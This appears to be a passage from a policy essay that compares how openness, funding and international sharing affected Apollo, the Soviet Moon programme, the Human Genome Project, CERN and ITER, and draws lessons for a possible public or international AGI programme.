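The Superconducting Super Collider shows how a programme that depends on annual votes can be cancelled when it loses political support. President Reagan approved it in 1987, when the estimate was about $4.4 billion. It was designed to collide protons in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. The cost climbed, the Cold War ended, and foreign partners contributed much less than the government had hoped. The House voted to stop the project in 1992, but the Senate rescued it. In October 1993 the House prevailed, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. The planned space station, which was also over budget, had survived by a single vote in the House that June.

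Open funding let Congress cancel the collider, and whether that was a mistake depends on whether the physics was worth the money. The annual votes themselves did damage, because a laboratory whose existence is in doubt every summer has trouble keeping staff and attracting partners, even in years when it keeps its funding.

Artemis, NASA's current programme to return astronauts to the Moon, has struggled with much the same goal as Apollo. In 2010 Congress told NASA to build the rocket and wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. In 2019 Vice President Mike Pence set a 2024 deadline for a landing. Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026, but NASA's target for a landing is now 2028.

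Money is one reason Apollo moved faster than NASA's current lunar programme. NASA received 5.3 per cent of the federal budget in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, and now gets about a third of 1 per cent. For 2021 it requested about $3.3 billion for a lunar lander, and Congress gave it $850 million. NASA then chose a single company, SpaceX, to build the lander. Blue Origin, which had lost the bid, challenged the decision with the government's auditors and then in court, and NASA's administrator said the dispute had delayed the work by nearly seven months. This delay clearly came from a public process, but from procurement law more than from debate in Congress. An AGI programme that openly chose among rival companies could expect similar lawsuits.

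Large projects usually run late. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by the Danish megaproject scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, draws on Flyvbjerg's data on more than 16,000 projects. It reports that only 8.5 per cent met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. Information technology projects overran their budgets by an average of 73 per cent, but solar farms, which builders assemble from thousands of identical parts, overran by about 1 per cent. An AGI programme would combine both kinds of work, since data centres are fairly repetitive and research is not. No comparable data exist for classified programmes, so the overruns can't be blamed on openness.

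### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet attempt to land people on the Moon is the closest thing to a control case for Apollo, because it had the same goal in the same decade. The Soviet government published no budget or deadline for the attempt and denied until 1989 that it had made one.

The Soviet Moon programme began late and was badly divided. The leadership approved a landing only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. It gave the job to Sergei Korolev, whose engineers had launched Sputnik and Gagarin, but kept a rival designer, Vladimir Chelomei, working on a separate flight around the Moon. Korolev had also fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet maker of rocket engines, over which fuels to use. Korolev turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, a designer of aircraft engines, whose rocket engines were so small that the N1 rocket needed 30 of them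 in its first stage.

Korolev died in January 1966. To save money and time, his bureau had not built a stand for test-firing the N1's whole first stage, though NASA had one for the Saturn V. All four N1 launches failed. The second destroyed its launch pad on 3 July 1969, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed, and the government gave up on the rocket in 1974.

Secrecy may have made some of the Soviet programme's problems worse. In the United States, a congressman could have asked in public why two organisations were building separate Moon programmes, while Soviet designers only had to answer that question within a small circle. But the Soviet programme also had a smaller economy behind it, started later and lost its chief designer. The same secret system had beaten the Americans to the first satellite and the first man in orbit, so it could move quickly.

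The Soviet Union also concealed a fatal fire in a test chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died after the fire in March 1961, and the public learned of it only in 1986. Earlier disclosure might have made NASA's engineers more careful, although fires in American test chambers had already shown them a similar danger. Neither openness nor secrecy prevented fatal accidents. Vladimir Komarov died in April 1967 when the parachute of his Soyuz 1 spacecraft failed, three months after a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew.

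### What made Apollo fast

Money was probably the largest cause of Apollo's speed. The Planetary Society argues that space projects need most of their money early, because otherwise hard problems stay unsolved and the delays add to the cost. Apollo's spending peaked three years before the landing. NASA has rarely had such early funding since, and most of its later programmes have missed their original schedules.

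Congress funded Apollo because it feared the Soviet Union. NASA's funding began to fall before the first Moon landing, from $5.25 billion in 1965 to $3.75 billion in 1970, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. This was partly because NASA had finished most of the building, but the fear was also fading and the Vietnam War was expensive. The commitment was strong while it lasted. Kennedy gave Apollo the highest national priority in April 1962, according to the JFK Library's *James E. Webb's Career*, and Johnson kept supporting it after Kennedy's death.

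Kennedy had also picked a goal that engineers could reach with existing science. Low's group concluded in February 1961 that a landing needed no inventions or breakthroughs, and thought it could happen in 1968 or 1969 if spacecraft could meet and dock in space. That forecast was right. The engineering was still very hard. The main engine, which NASA had begun developing under Eisenhower, kept blowing up in tests. Engineers fixed it by setting off small bombs inside the running engine and rearranging its fuel injectors until the flame steadied itself after every blast.

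These causes fit the other cases better than openness or secrecy does. The Manhattan Project and the Soviet Moon programme were both secret, but the first had ample money, a feared rival and a definite goal and succeeded, while the second lacked money and unity and failed. Artemis and the Super Collider were open and had clear goals, but Congress was unwilling to pay whatever they cost. Apollo therefore shows that an open programme can be fast, but not that openness made it fast. Openness may have helped a little, because Kennedy had publicly set a deadline that his successors would have been embarrassed to miss.

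The delays caused by openness were small by comparison. Congress took twelve weeks to pass the first appropriation and was late with every one after that. Its largest budget cut probably postponed the landing by some months, though nobody can separate that from the delay caused by the fire. Such delays hardly mattered in a programme lasting eight years, but they would matter much more in an AGI race of the kind Aschenbrenner describes.

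## The Human Genome Project and the effects of publishing results

NASA could show everyone Apollo's main product, a landing, without giving anything away, but the Human Genome Project's product was information, so publishing its results meant giving away what taxpayers had paid for. Between 1990 and 2003, scientists in six countries worked out the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. They put most of this sequence online long before they described it in a journal. Unlike Apollo and CERN, the project also had a private competitor.

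### How the project got its money

The first serious plan came from the Department of Energy, which studied genetic mutations because of its work on radiation. In late 1985 Charles DeLisi, who ran the department's health research, proposed sequencing all human DNA. The proposal suited the department's weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, which wanted work that did not depend on the Cold War. In 1987 Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico asked a panel on the laboratories' future, "What happens if peace breaks out?" *The Human Genome Project* is the most detailed account of these years. It is by Cook-Deegan, who took part in some of the events while on Congress's technical staff. He notes that DeLisi agreed a multiyear budget with the White House in December 1986, seven weeks before his scientific advisers first discussed costs.

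Many biologists depended on small grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and feared that a huge genome project would take their money. At a meeting in June 1986, the Nobel laureate Walter Gilbert guessed that sequencing would cost $1 per base, or about $3 billion. Another laureate, David Baltimore, thought it would take 100 years. That estimate would have been about right with the technology of 1985, according to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology.

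Two reports in 1988 made the project respectable. A committee of scientists wrote the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome*, which recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years. The total of $3 billion matched Gilbert's figure, but his covered only sequencing, while the committee's also included maps, better machines and the DNA of other species. The committee wanted to postpone large-scale sequencing until it became cheaper. It insisted on free access to the data for everyone, and it asked for a single lead agency without saying which. Time's *The Gene Hunt* credits this report with turning scientific opinion in the project's favour.

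The other report, *Mapping Our Genes* (1988), by Congress's advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, warned that choosing a lead agency would start a long fight between congressional committees. It also put the genome work in a different category from the Manhattan Project and Apollo, because the work needed less money and no giant facility, and would not end in a single event. The results would be useful before the project was finished, like a road map that is still being updated. The geneticist Walter Bodmer had made the same point in 1986, saying that there was no use in getting someone a third of the way to Mars, but that a third of the genome would be valuable. This is a large part of why early publication made sense.

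NIH and the Department of Energy still fought over who would lead the project. NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, said the Department of Energy's plan was like the National Bureau of Standards proposing to build the B-2 bomber. Domenici introduced a bill to put the secretary of energy in charge. The Senate then voted 88 to 1 for a milder bill that would create a joint task force. In autumn 1988 the two agencies signed an agreement to discourage the House from passing the Senate bill.

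No single law set up the Human Genome Project. NIH could start without new authorization because its existing mandate already covered genetic research. Its genome centre got its own statute only in 1993. Congress exercised control mainly through yearly appropriations, sometimes with little deliberation. For 1988, the House voted NIH $30 million for genome research and the Senate voted $6 million. They settled on the midpoint of $18 million, which automatic budget cuts reduced to $17.2 million. By 1990, NIH and the Department of Energy together had about $87 million, less than half of what the National Research Council had recommended.

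Cook-Deegan believes the project started sooner because of the rivalry, since NIH would not have moved so fast without a competitor. He also found that most of the public still knew little about the project three years after it began. Anyone could read the reports and attend the hearings, but few people outside science did. An AGI programme could meet every formal requirement for openness and still begin without most voters noticing.

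### The five-year plans

Senate staff wrote a demand for a joint strategy into the report on the 1989 appropriations. Scientists and officials worked out most of the strategy at a retreat in August 1989, and the agencies published the first five-year plan in 1990. They replaced it in 1993 and again in 1998. In 2003 Francis Collins, who had led NIH's part of the project since 1993, and two colleagues published a list of the project's targets and results. The table gives the main ones.

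| Target | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A map of 600–1,500 markers for tracing genes through families | 3,000 markers | September 1994 |
| A physical map with 30,000 landmarks | 52,000 landmarks | October 1998 |
| Capacity to sequence 500 million bases a year for under 25 cents each | More than 1.4 billion a year for under 9 cents each | November 2002 |
| 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome, at 99.99% accuracy | 99% of it, at that accuracy | April 2003 |

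The project's leaders chose these targets and judged the results themselves, as NASA did with its missions. But the sequence was online, so a rival or a sceptic could download it and look for mistakes. The price per base was harder for outsiders to verify.

The list makes the record look slightly better than it was. The 1990 plan aimed to reduce the cost of sequencing to 50 cents per base within five years, but the large laboratories reached that price only around 1998, after the agencies had replaced the plan. Replacing plans early was reasonable in a field that changed so fast, but it made missed targets easy to overlook.

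The word "complete" also needed a definition. In 2003, about 8 per cent of the genome was still missing, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read. Scientists filled it in only in 2022. The project had specified in advance which part it meant to finish, so it still met its target. Without that definition, people could have argued for years about whether it had succeeded, as they probably would about AGI.

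The project finished more than two years before its original deadline of 2005. The American share of the cost was about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than the planned $3 billion. Most megaprojects do much worse, and openness probably explains little of the difference. Sequencing, unlike building a Moon rocket, repeats the same small task millions of times, so every improvement in the machines made all the remaining work cheaper.

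### Releasing the data every day

Under a rule from 1992, American laboratories in the project had six months to release their maps and sequences. In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the main sequencing effort. They agreed that laboratories would automatically release any stretch longer than 1,000 bases, preferably every day, and would send finished sequence to public databases immediately. These rules became known as the Bermuda Principles.

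John Sulston of Britain and Robert Waterston of the United States proposed releasing sequence data daily. They had worked together on the DNA of a tiny worm, and *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to the habits of worm researchers. Sulston and Waterston's motives were mostly practical. Laboratories that could see one another's work would avoid sequencing the same stretch twice and find errors sooner, and journals published too slowly for this.

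The other motive was to limit patents. Patent offices reject claims on things that are already public, so daily release stopped companies from patenting genes whose function nobody knew. It did not stop them from patenting uses of a well-understood gene, such as the one for insulin, and the project's leaders did not want it to. (Governments were tempted by patents too. In 1991 and 1992 NIH applied for patents on thousands of gene fragments found by one of its scientists, Craig Venter. James Watson, who then led NIH's genome work, opposed this and resigned in 1992 after quarrelling with NIH's director. NIH gave up the applications in 1994.)

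Several people in Bermuda objected to daily release. Some feared that unchecked data would mislead other researchers, and asked why a week's or a month's delay would matter. One delegate said many colleagues were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see their mistakes. Scientists also risked having someone else publish the first analysis of their data. The project's leaders revised the rules several times between 1998 and 2003 to protect scientists from this.

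Some governments objected to the project's rules on releasing data. Germany, France and Japan had existing or planned policies that encouraged patents or restricted the release of data, and some of these gave national companies early access. But NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing. American leaders warned Germany and Japan that they could lose their place in the project if they did not comply, and China had to accept the rules when it joined in 1999.

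Even so, some laboratory heads never tried to release data daily, and Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the rule as partly aspirational. The rule held as well as it did because two funders who agreed controlled most of the money. A project with more evenly divided funding might have ended up with a weaker rule.

### The ethics programme

When NIH put Watson in charge of its genome office in October 1988, he announced that the office should spend some of its money on the ethics of its work. It set aside 3 per cent of its budget for research into ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether insurers would reject people with risky genes. At a hearing in November 1989, Senator Al Gore interrupted a Department of Energy official to ask whether the department had made a similar promise. It had not, and Gore strongly suggested that it should. The department later made the promise, and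 in 1993 Congress raised NIH's minimum to 5 per cent.

This probably made it the best-funded bioethics programme in the world at the time, but critics complained that it had little influence on decisions. It mainly paid academics to write studies. Its advisory group could not delay any research, and it depended on the agencies it was supposed to advise. In 1992 a House committee called for an independent body to make policy on genetic information. Lori Andrews, who later chaired the advisory group, resigned in 1996 over its lack of support and independence, and the agencies disbanded it the following year.

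In the 1990s, researchers in the programme recommended protections against genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers. Congress enacted such protections only in 2008, five years after the sequence was finished, and the law does not cover life insurance.

The advisers' lack of power to stop the work did limited harm in the Human Genome Project, because most of the dangers came from how insurers and employers might later use genetic tests, and stopping the sequencing would not have removed them. If an AGI project built a system that its staff could not control, the danger would arise inside the laboratory, and advisers with a generous research budget but no power to stop the work would be much less useful.

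### The contest with Celera

In May 1998 Venter, who had left NIH in 1992, announced that a new company would sequence the human genome within three years for about $300 million. The company, soon named Celera Genomics, was backed by Perkin-Elmer, which made the leading sequencing machines. Venter planned to break the whole genome into small pieces, read them all and have computers put them back in order. The public project was first dividing the genome into larger mapped sections, which was slower but made assembly mistakes less likely.

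Celera promised to release its data every three months, though nothing obliged it to. It intended to patent some genes and sell subscriptions to its database. Some critics of the public project asked why taxpayers should keep paying for work that a company would do faster.

The public project responded by speeding up. Within days the Wellcome Trust had greatly increased its funding for sequencing in Britain. In its plan of October 1998, the project brought the completion date forward from 2005 to 2003 and added a "working draft", to be ready by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft forward again, to spring 2000. Five large centres took over most of the work. (They bought many of their machines from Perkin-Elmer, which therefore profited from both sides.)

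Celera downloaded the data that the public laboratories released each night, but the public project could not add Celera's human data to its own because Celera did not let users redistribute it. The human sequence Celera published in 2001 combined its own readings, which covered the genome about five times, with public data that covered it almost three more times. Sulston, Waterston and a colleague argued that Celera's method had not been shown to work without the public data, but Celera's scientists denied this. The two sides had cooperated better on the fruit fly, whose genome Celera sequenced with university scientists and published in March 2000.

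That same month, talks about combining the human genome projects collapsed. On 14 March, President Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair said that scientists everywhere should have free access to the raw human sequence. Investors took this as a threat to gene patents, and Celera's shares lost about a fifth of their value in a day.

Aristides Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's part of the project, then invited Collins and Venter to his house and helped them agree to share the credit. On 26 June 2000, Collins and Venter stood beside Clinton at the White House as he announced that both had a first draft, though both drafts still had many gaps. Jim Kent, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had assembled the public draft four days earlier with a program he had written in about a month. The university posted the draft online on 7 July.

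The two groups published their papers in February 2001. *Science* let Celera keep its data on its own website instead of depositing it in the usual public database. But as the free sequence improved, customers had less reason to pay for Celera's. Venter left the company in January 2002, and in 2005 Celera deposited its human data in the public database.

Daily release helped Celera, which gave little back, but it also ruined Celera's main business. It gave the public project a political defence too. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the project's supporters could point out in 1998 that scientists around the world were already using its data. The competition probably brought the sequence forward by a year or two, so Celera deserves some of the credit for the project's speed. A state AGI programme would be in a weaker position, because AI companies are already ahead and could add whatever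 it published to their own, better systems.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used the contest between Celera and the public Human Genome Project to measure the effect of restricting results. Some gene sequences were at first available only from Celera. Academics could view the sequences free of charge but could not share them, and companies had to pay. These restrictions lasted at most two years, until the public project had sequenced the same genes.

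NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains that the Human Genome Project and Celera took different approaches to sequencing, so which of them reached a gene first was partly a matter of chance. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that had been public from the start. She counted later scientific papers that linked each gene to a disease or trait, and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it. Celera's restrictions reduced this later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30 per cent. The gap did not close once the genes became public, probably because researchers had already learned more about the open genes and kept building on what they knew.

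The public laboratories may have sequenced the most promising genes first, which could also explain why Celera's genes were studied less. Williams dealt with this partly by comparing genes sequenced in the same year, and by following the same genes before and after they became public, and the gap remained. But researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have studied others instead, so total research may have fallen by much less than 20 per cent.

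Williams compared what happened with a world in which Celera's genes had always been public, not with a world without Celera, in which scientists might have waited longer for some of those genes. Her result therefore measures the damage the restrictions did but does not show that the company did more harm than good.

Later research has narrowed the lesson. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared human genes in successful patent applications with those in unsuccessful ones, and used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others. On average, the patents had no important effect on later research. One possible explanation is that patent applications become public, whereas Celera limited access to its data.

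In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Fiona Murray and colleagues found something closer to Williams's first result. In the late 1990s NIH negotiated easier academic access to certain genetically engineered mice whose use DuPont had restricted. Research with those mice then increased, and scientists used them to study a wider range of questions. In all three studies, access seems to matter more than ownership. A government could therefore own patents on an AI programme's discoveries without necessarily slowing later research, as long as other scientists could read and use the results.

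### What biologists keep back

All this evidence comes from a field in which publishing was fairly safe, since no army gained an advantage by reading the human genome first. Model weights are ready to use, but turning a gene sequence into a drug or a test takes years of laboratory work. The project could therefore publish its main product while companies still competed to make something from it.

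Biologists have also become less open since 2003, mainly to protect privacy. The Human Genome Project sequenced DNA from a few anonymous donors, but later studies combined the DNA of many thousands of people with their medical records. *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* (Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones, 2017) explains that the project's practice of releasing data daily and without conditions had to adapt to privacy constraints. NIH now makes researchers apply for access to much of this data. In 2008 it took summaries of pooled DNA off the open internet, after scientists showed that they could use such summaries to tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a pool.

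National security has since become another reason for restricting access. In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from its controlled databases, which include large collections of human genetic data. China had helped sequence the human genome under the Bermuda Principles and could use the result like everyone else.

Some biological results are dangerous in themselves. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked two research teams to leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board changed its mind the following March, after the teams had revised their papers, and both appeared in full. It had first seen the papers after the experiments were finished and one team had already presented its results at a conference.

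## CERN and the sharing of a project among governments

CERN's members pay into one budget and run one laboratory together, whereas the countries in the Human Genome Project mostly paid for their own laboratories and agreed on common rules. CERN began in 1954 with 12 member states and now has 25, with a budget of about 1.5 billion Swiss francs in 2026. It has built the world's most powerful particle accelerator openly but slowly, and its members have repeatedly argued over the cost.

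### The Convention

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". The article forbids work for military requirements and obliges CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. In 1993 CERN also gave up its rights to the software for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there, so that anyone could use it free of charge.

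The member states govern CERN through a Council, in which each has one vote. They pay in proportion to national income, averaged over the latest three years with available figures, though the Council can cap any country's share. Two-thirds of the members voting must approve the budget, and the Council must publish audited accounts. The staff may not take instructions from any government. A member that gives notice can normally leave at the end of the following financial year. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, both to save money, though Spain later returned.

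The CERN Convention requires member states to help scientific information circulate, but lets them withhold anything they think would harm their security if shared. The duty to publish therefore binds the laboratory, not the governments that fund it. Britain and France both built nuclear weapons in secret while funding CERN's open research.

### Why accelerators and not reactors

The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory in a message to a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, to support regional research centres, especially in Western Europe. Krige (2004), in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, argues that Rabi's proposal mattered because it showed Europeans that the United States would not obstruct them. Nuclear physics was still associated with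 bombs and state secrets, and the US government had long restricted what American physicists could share.

The United States had several reasons to help CERN. It wanted West Germany tied into European institutions, where German science could recover without serving a new army. American officials also believed that their weapons depended on basic discoveries made abroad, and the new hydrogen bomb programme was about to take many American physicists away from basic research. An open laboratory would also be useful to American intelligence, because American scientists could discreetly find out what their foreign colleagues, including those from the Soviet Union, could do.

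*Cern's Early History Revisited* (Schopper, 2005) gives more credit to Europeans. Schopper, a former head of CERN, points out that several physicists and politicians had proposed such a laboratory before Rabi spoke, and that Rabi left the work to them afterwards. The two accounts are compatible, since Europeans could have wanted CERN and still needed American approval.

Rabi insisted that the laboratory should have accelerators but no reactor. He thought a reactor's link to atomic power would make each government protect its own industry and dealings with Washington. Krige (2005), in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, adds that a reactor, which the French wanted, would have excluded Germany because Allied law still barred Germans from building reactors. An accelerator had no obvious military or industrial use.

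Later attempts to share reactors partly bear Rabi out. In 1957 six European governments founded Euratom, partly to develop nuclear power together. They continued to back competing national designs, and by the late 1960s they could not agree on a joint research programme. But about a dozen countries jointly ran an experimental reactor called Dragon in southern England for roughly a decade.

The founders of CERN took nearly five years to get from de Broglie's message to a Convention in force. Seifert, in *all sounds good except when you look*, an informal history written to encourage a CERN for AI, credits the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi with much of the persuasion. Amaldi had turned down a job in Chicago partly because of the secrecy there. Engineers began designing the machines under an interim agreement of February 1952, and digging started in Geneva four months before the Convention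 took effect.

They also had help from the United States, the leading country. In 1952 physicists at Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York, told visitors from CERN about a new way to focus a beam with magnets, which made a much more powerful accelerator affordable. CERN's accelerator using this method started in November 1959, several months before Brookhaven's own. The United States lost little by sharing the method, because nobody could turn a proton beam into a military advantage. An American AI laboratory with a comparable discovery would have far more reason to keep it secret.

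### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets that steers two beams of protons into each other. CERN saved a great deal of money by putting it in a tunnel it already had. Physicists wanted it mainly to look for the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass.

In June 1994 Germany and Britain refused to approve the collider until France and Switzerland, CERN's hosts, offered to pay extra. They also disliked the voting rules. According to Hansard (1994), the record of the British parliament, a minister complained that four countries paid 70 per cent of the budget, but ten countries that paid 8 per cent between them could vote to increase spending. (The Convention requires two-thirds of the votes for the budget itself, so there the ten would have needed three more of the 19 members.)

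The Council approved the LHC that December, and the hosts offered extra money. CERN (1994) announced that important financial decisions would now need a "double majority", meaning most of the member states, together paying at least 70 per cent of the budget. Germany and Britain together paid more than a third, so they could now block a budget. CERN kept one vote for each country, but for financial decisions it had moved towards weighted voting like Intelsat's.

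To keep the cost down, the Council approved a collider with a third of its magnets missing. It would start in 2004 at 10 TeV (trillion electronvolts) and get the remaining magnets by 2008, raising its energy to 14 TeV. Luciano Maiani, who later ran CERN, says in *The LHC Timeline* (2017) that many people thought this version unworkable. CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* also describes the plan as largely impractical. The plan's real purpose was to give the managers two years to find money elsewhere.

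The managers found the money. Japan, Canada, India and Russia agreed to help, and the United States tentatively offered $530 million, mostly in equipment and work by its own scientists and companies. In August 1996 Germany, which was still paying for reunification, asked to contribute less. The others refused to make an exception, and Germany threatened to leave and rejoin on different terms. CERN's director-general told Physics Today that outvoting Germany and Britain would not have produced "a stable solution" (*CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later*, 1997).

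In December 1996 the Council therefore cut every member's planned contributions by 7.5 to 9.3 per cent. Maiani puts the cut at 600–700 million francs over the construction period. The Americans were unhappy, because they had offered their money to improve the machine, not to reduce what the members paid. At the December meeting the Council also approved the complete collider, to be ready by 2005 for 2.6 billion francs (about $1.9 billion).

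The budget had no reserve for unexpected costs. A Dutch delegate told Physics Today so at the time, which made the weakness public almost five years before it caused a crisis. Making it public gave nobody a reason to fix it, because every government preferred the lower figure.

In 2001 companies' bids for the main magnet contracts were about 30 per cent higher than CERN expected. Maiani then asked for a full estimate of what the project still needed, which came to 850 million francs more than planned. About 480 million of that was for the machine, and most of the rest was for computing, detectors and other things that nobody had properly costed. The Dutch delegate asked Maiani to resign. Maiani blames the overrun on an old habit of budgeting 80 when engineers asked for 100 and leaving them to find the savings.

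CERN's members kept the collider project going. The Council set up an outside review under Robert Aymar, director of the international fusion project ITER, according to CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002). Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) reported that the reviewers wanted detailed spending records and a reserve for unexpected costs. To pay for the overrun, CERN cut its other research, borrowed money and moved the collider's start to 2007 so that it could use part of its normal budget from later years.

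CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in front of the world's press on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets overheated during a test. Helium burst out of the cooling system and damaged dozens of magnets. By November, Strickland (2008), in *LHC's Repairs Will Cost More and Take Even Longer Than Hoped*, was reporting a repair bill of $21 million and a delay until the next summer. *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025) exaggerates when it claims that the accident went unnoticed, luckily for CERN, because the bank Lehman Brothers had just collapsed.

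Repairs lasted until November 2009, and experiments began in earnest the following March, at half the planned energy. On 4 July 2012 CERN announced that it had found the Higgs boson. The collider did not exceed 10 TeV until 2015, although that energy was first promised for 2004.

CERN therefore took more than 15 years to get the LHC from approval to its main experiments, about twice as long as Apollo took to reach the Moon. But the American collider that Congress cancelled in 1993 never ran. Congress could end that project with one vote, whereas a government that wanted to stop the LHC would have had to persuade its partners or leave CERN. Sharing made the LHC slower to approve and harder to cancel, and the difficulty of cancelling would also be a drawback if the technology were dangerous.

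### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They spent years arguing over whether to build it in France or Japan, and settled the matter in 2005 by promising Japan extra staff posts and contracts. In November 2006 they signed the agreement to build it.

CERN's members contribute mostly cash, but ITER's members contribute about nine-tenths of their share as components made at home. Each government wanted its own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor. As a result, Europe and South Korea each made sections of the same steel vessel, and six members made superconducting material for a single set of magnets. ITER's central managers have little power over the factories when parts are late or do not fit. In 2022 the managers disclosed that some vessel sections had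 irregular edges that made them hard to weld together, and that cooling pipes had cracked.

| | LHC | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Members commit | December 1994 | November 2006 |
| First start date announced | 2004 | 2016 |
| Actual or planned start of research | 2010 | 2034 |
| How members mostly pay | Cash | Components |

The 2034 date comes from a schedule that ITER's managers presented in 2024, which also puts full fusion experiments in 2039 and adds about €5 billion to the cost. The reactor planned for 2034 is more complete than the one planned for 2016, so the delay is not quite as long as it looks. The system of national components explains only part of the delay, because a fusion reactor is harder to build than another collider and the pandemic stopped factories.

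The same system makes ITER's total cost hard to determine. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated it at $65 billion, while ITER's managers said about $22 billion. The estimates differed partly because no common account records what each country spends on its own components. An observer can look up ITER's members, goals and deadlines, but not a reliable total cost.

### Russia and the next collider

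CERN worked with Soviet physicists during the Cold War, and joint experiments at an accelerator near Moscow continued after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. CERN ended most of its cooperation with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine. The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and let the cooperation agreement expire on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes had to join an institute elsewhere or lose their access to CERN. CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory in Dubna, Russia, and many Ukrainian physicists thought this was inconsistent.

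ITER kept Russia as a full member, and Russian factories continued to deliver parts. Russia had never been a member of CERN, and CERN could replace Russia's contribution fairly easily, but ITER would have struggled to replace some of the Russian components. A joint AI project would face the same choice about whether to keep a member if that member controlled something the others could not get elsewhere, such as advanced chips.

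CERN now wants to build the Future Circular Collider, a ring about 91 kilometres around. The first version would cost about 15 billion francs, or ten years of CERN's budget, and would start running in the late 2040s. An official in Germany's research ministry said in 2024 that the plan was unaffordable. A European strategy group nevertheless recommended it in December 2025, and private donors have promised about $1 billion. The member states expect to decide around 2028. Some physicists fear it would take money from smaller experiments, and nobody can promise a discovery comparable to the Higgs boson. Seifert calls it a toy and would rather Europe used its best people for something else.

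### CERN's form applied to AI

Krige thinks a new world laboratory could succeed only if it suited American and European foreign policy as well as science. CERN met that condition because its founders chose to build an accelerator and not a reactor. AGI is much more like a reactor, since it would have immediate commercial and military uses. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, says founding any such body is probably harder now than after the Second World War, because most leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China.

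Bostrom also questions how a CERN for AGI could stop spies from taking its research, code or models before they were safe to release, since its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection. Spies have little reason to target CERN because it publishes its results. An AGI laboratory would have to abandon that rule and probably let governments vet its staff, which would make it much less like CERN. AI companies face the same risk to a lesser degree, since they also employ people from many countries but can dismiss a suspected spy without starting a dispute between their owners' governments.

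He also doubts that an international body could keep up with a company or a national crash programme. CERN's history mostly supports him, though AI hardware would be easier to share than an accelerator. Chatham House points out that data centres consist of standard units, so a new institute could expand more quickly. Members could contribute computing power without ITER's problem of parts that do not fit. Bargaining over votes and money would probably be the slow part. CERN's members spent years bargaining over the search for a particle, and they would have far more to argue about in a project to build AGI.

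Bostrom's strongest objection is that a joint project would not stop companies or governments from building AGI separately. He doubts that any version now feasible would be large enough to get far ahead of them. Preventing rival projects would require every country able to build AGI to sign a binding agreement not to build it separately. He concedes that a CERN for AGI might be fairer to the rest of the world than a national project, and that states might give up their own efforts more readily for it than for an American company.

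CERN never needed such an agreement, because the loser of a race in physics loses only prestige. In 2000 some physicists thought they had glimpsed the Higgs boson at LEP, CERN's existing accelerator. Running LEP for another year would have delayed the LHC and cost about 120 million francs, which the Council would not provide. According to *The LHC Timeline*, Maiani closed LEP, and some people accused him of selling the Higgs boson to the Americans, who might now find it first with their own accelerator. The signal turned out to be false. The members of an AGI project would find it much harder to stop if they thought a rival was about to succeed.

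Other critics consider the idea a distraction. They think the world needs enforcement more than research, and that a new public laboratory would end up two or three generations behind the companies. They want governments to agree first on "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, and then to create an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They think a joint laboratory would help only if the companies paused and merged into it, which these critics do not expect.

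This is a good objection to a laboratory that tries to catch up with the companies. However, nuclear history does not quite follow the proposed order. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, 11 years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, so the inspectors came before the main limit they now enforce. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count uranium, but experts do not yet agree on the tests that AI inspectors would need to detect dangerous abilities. A joint laboratory could develop those tests.

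### A laboratory for safety research

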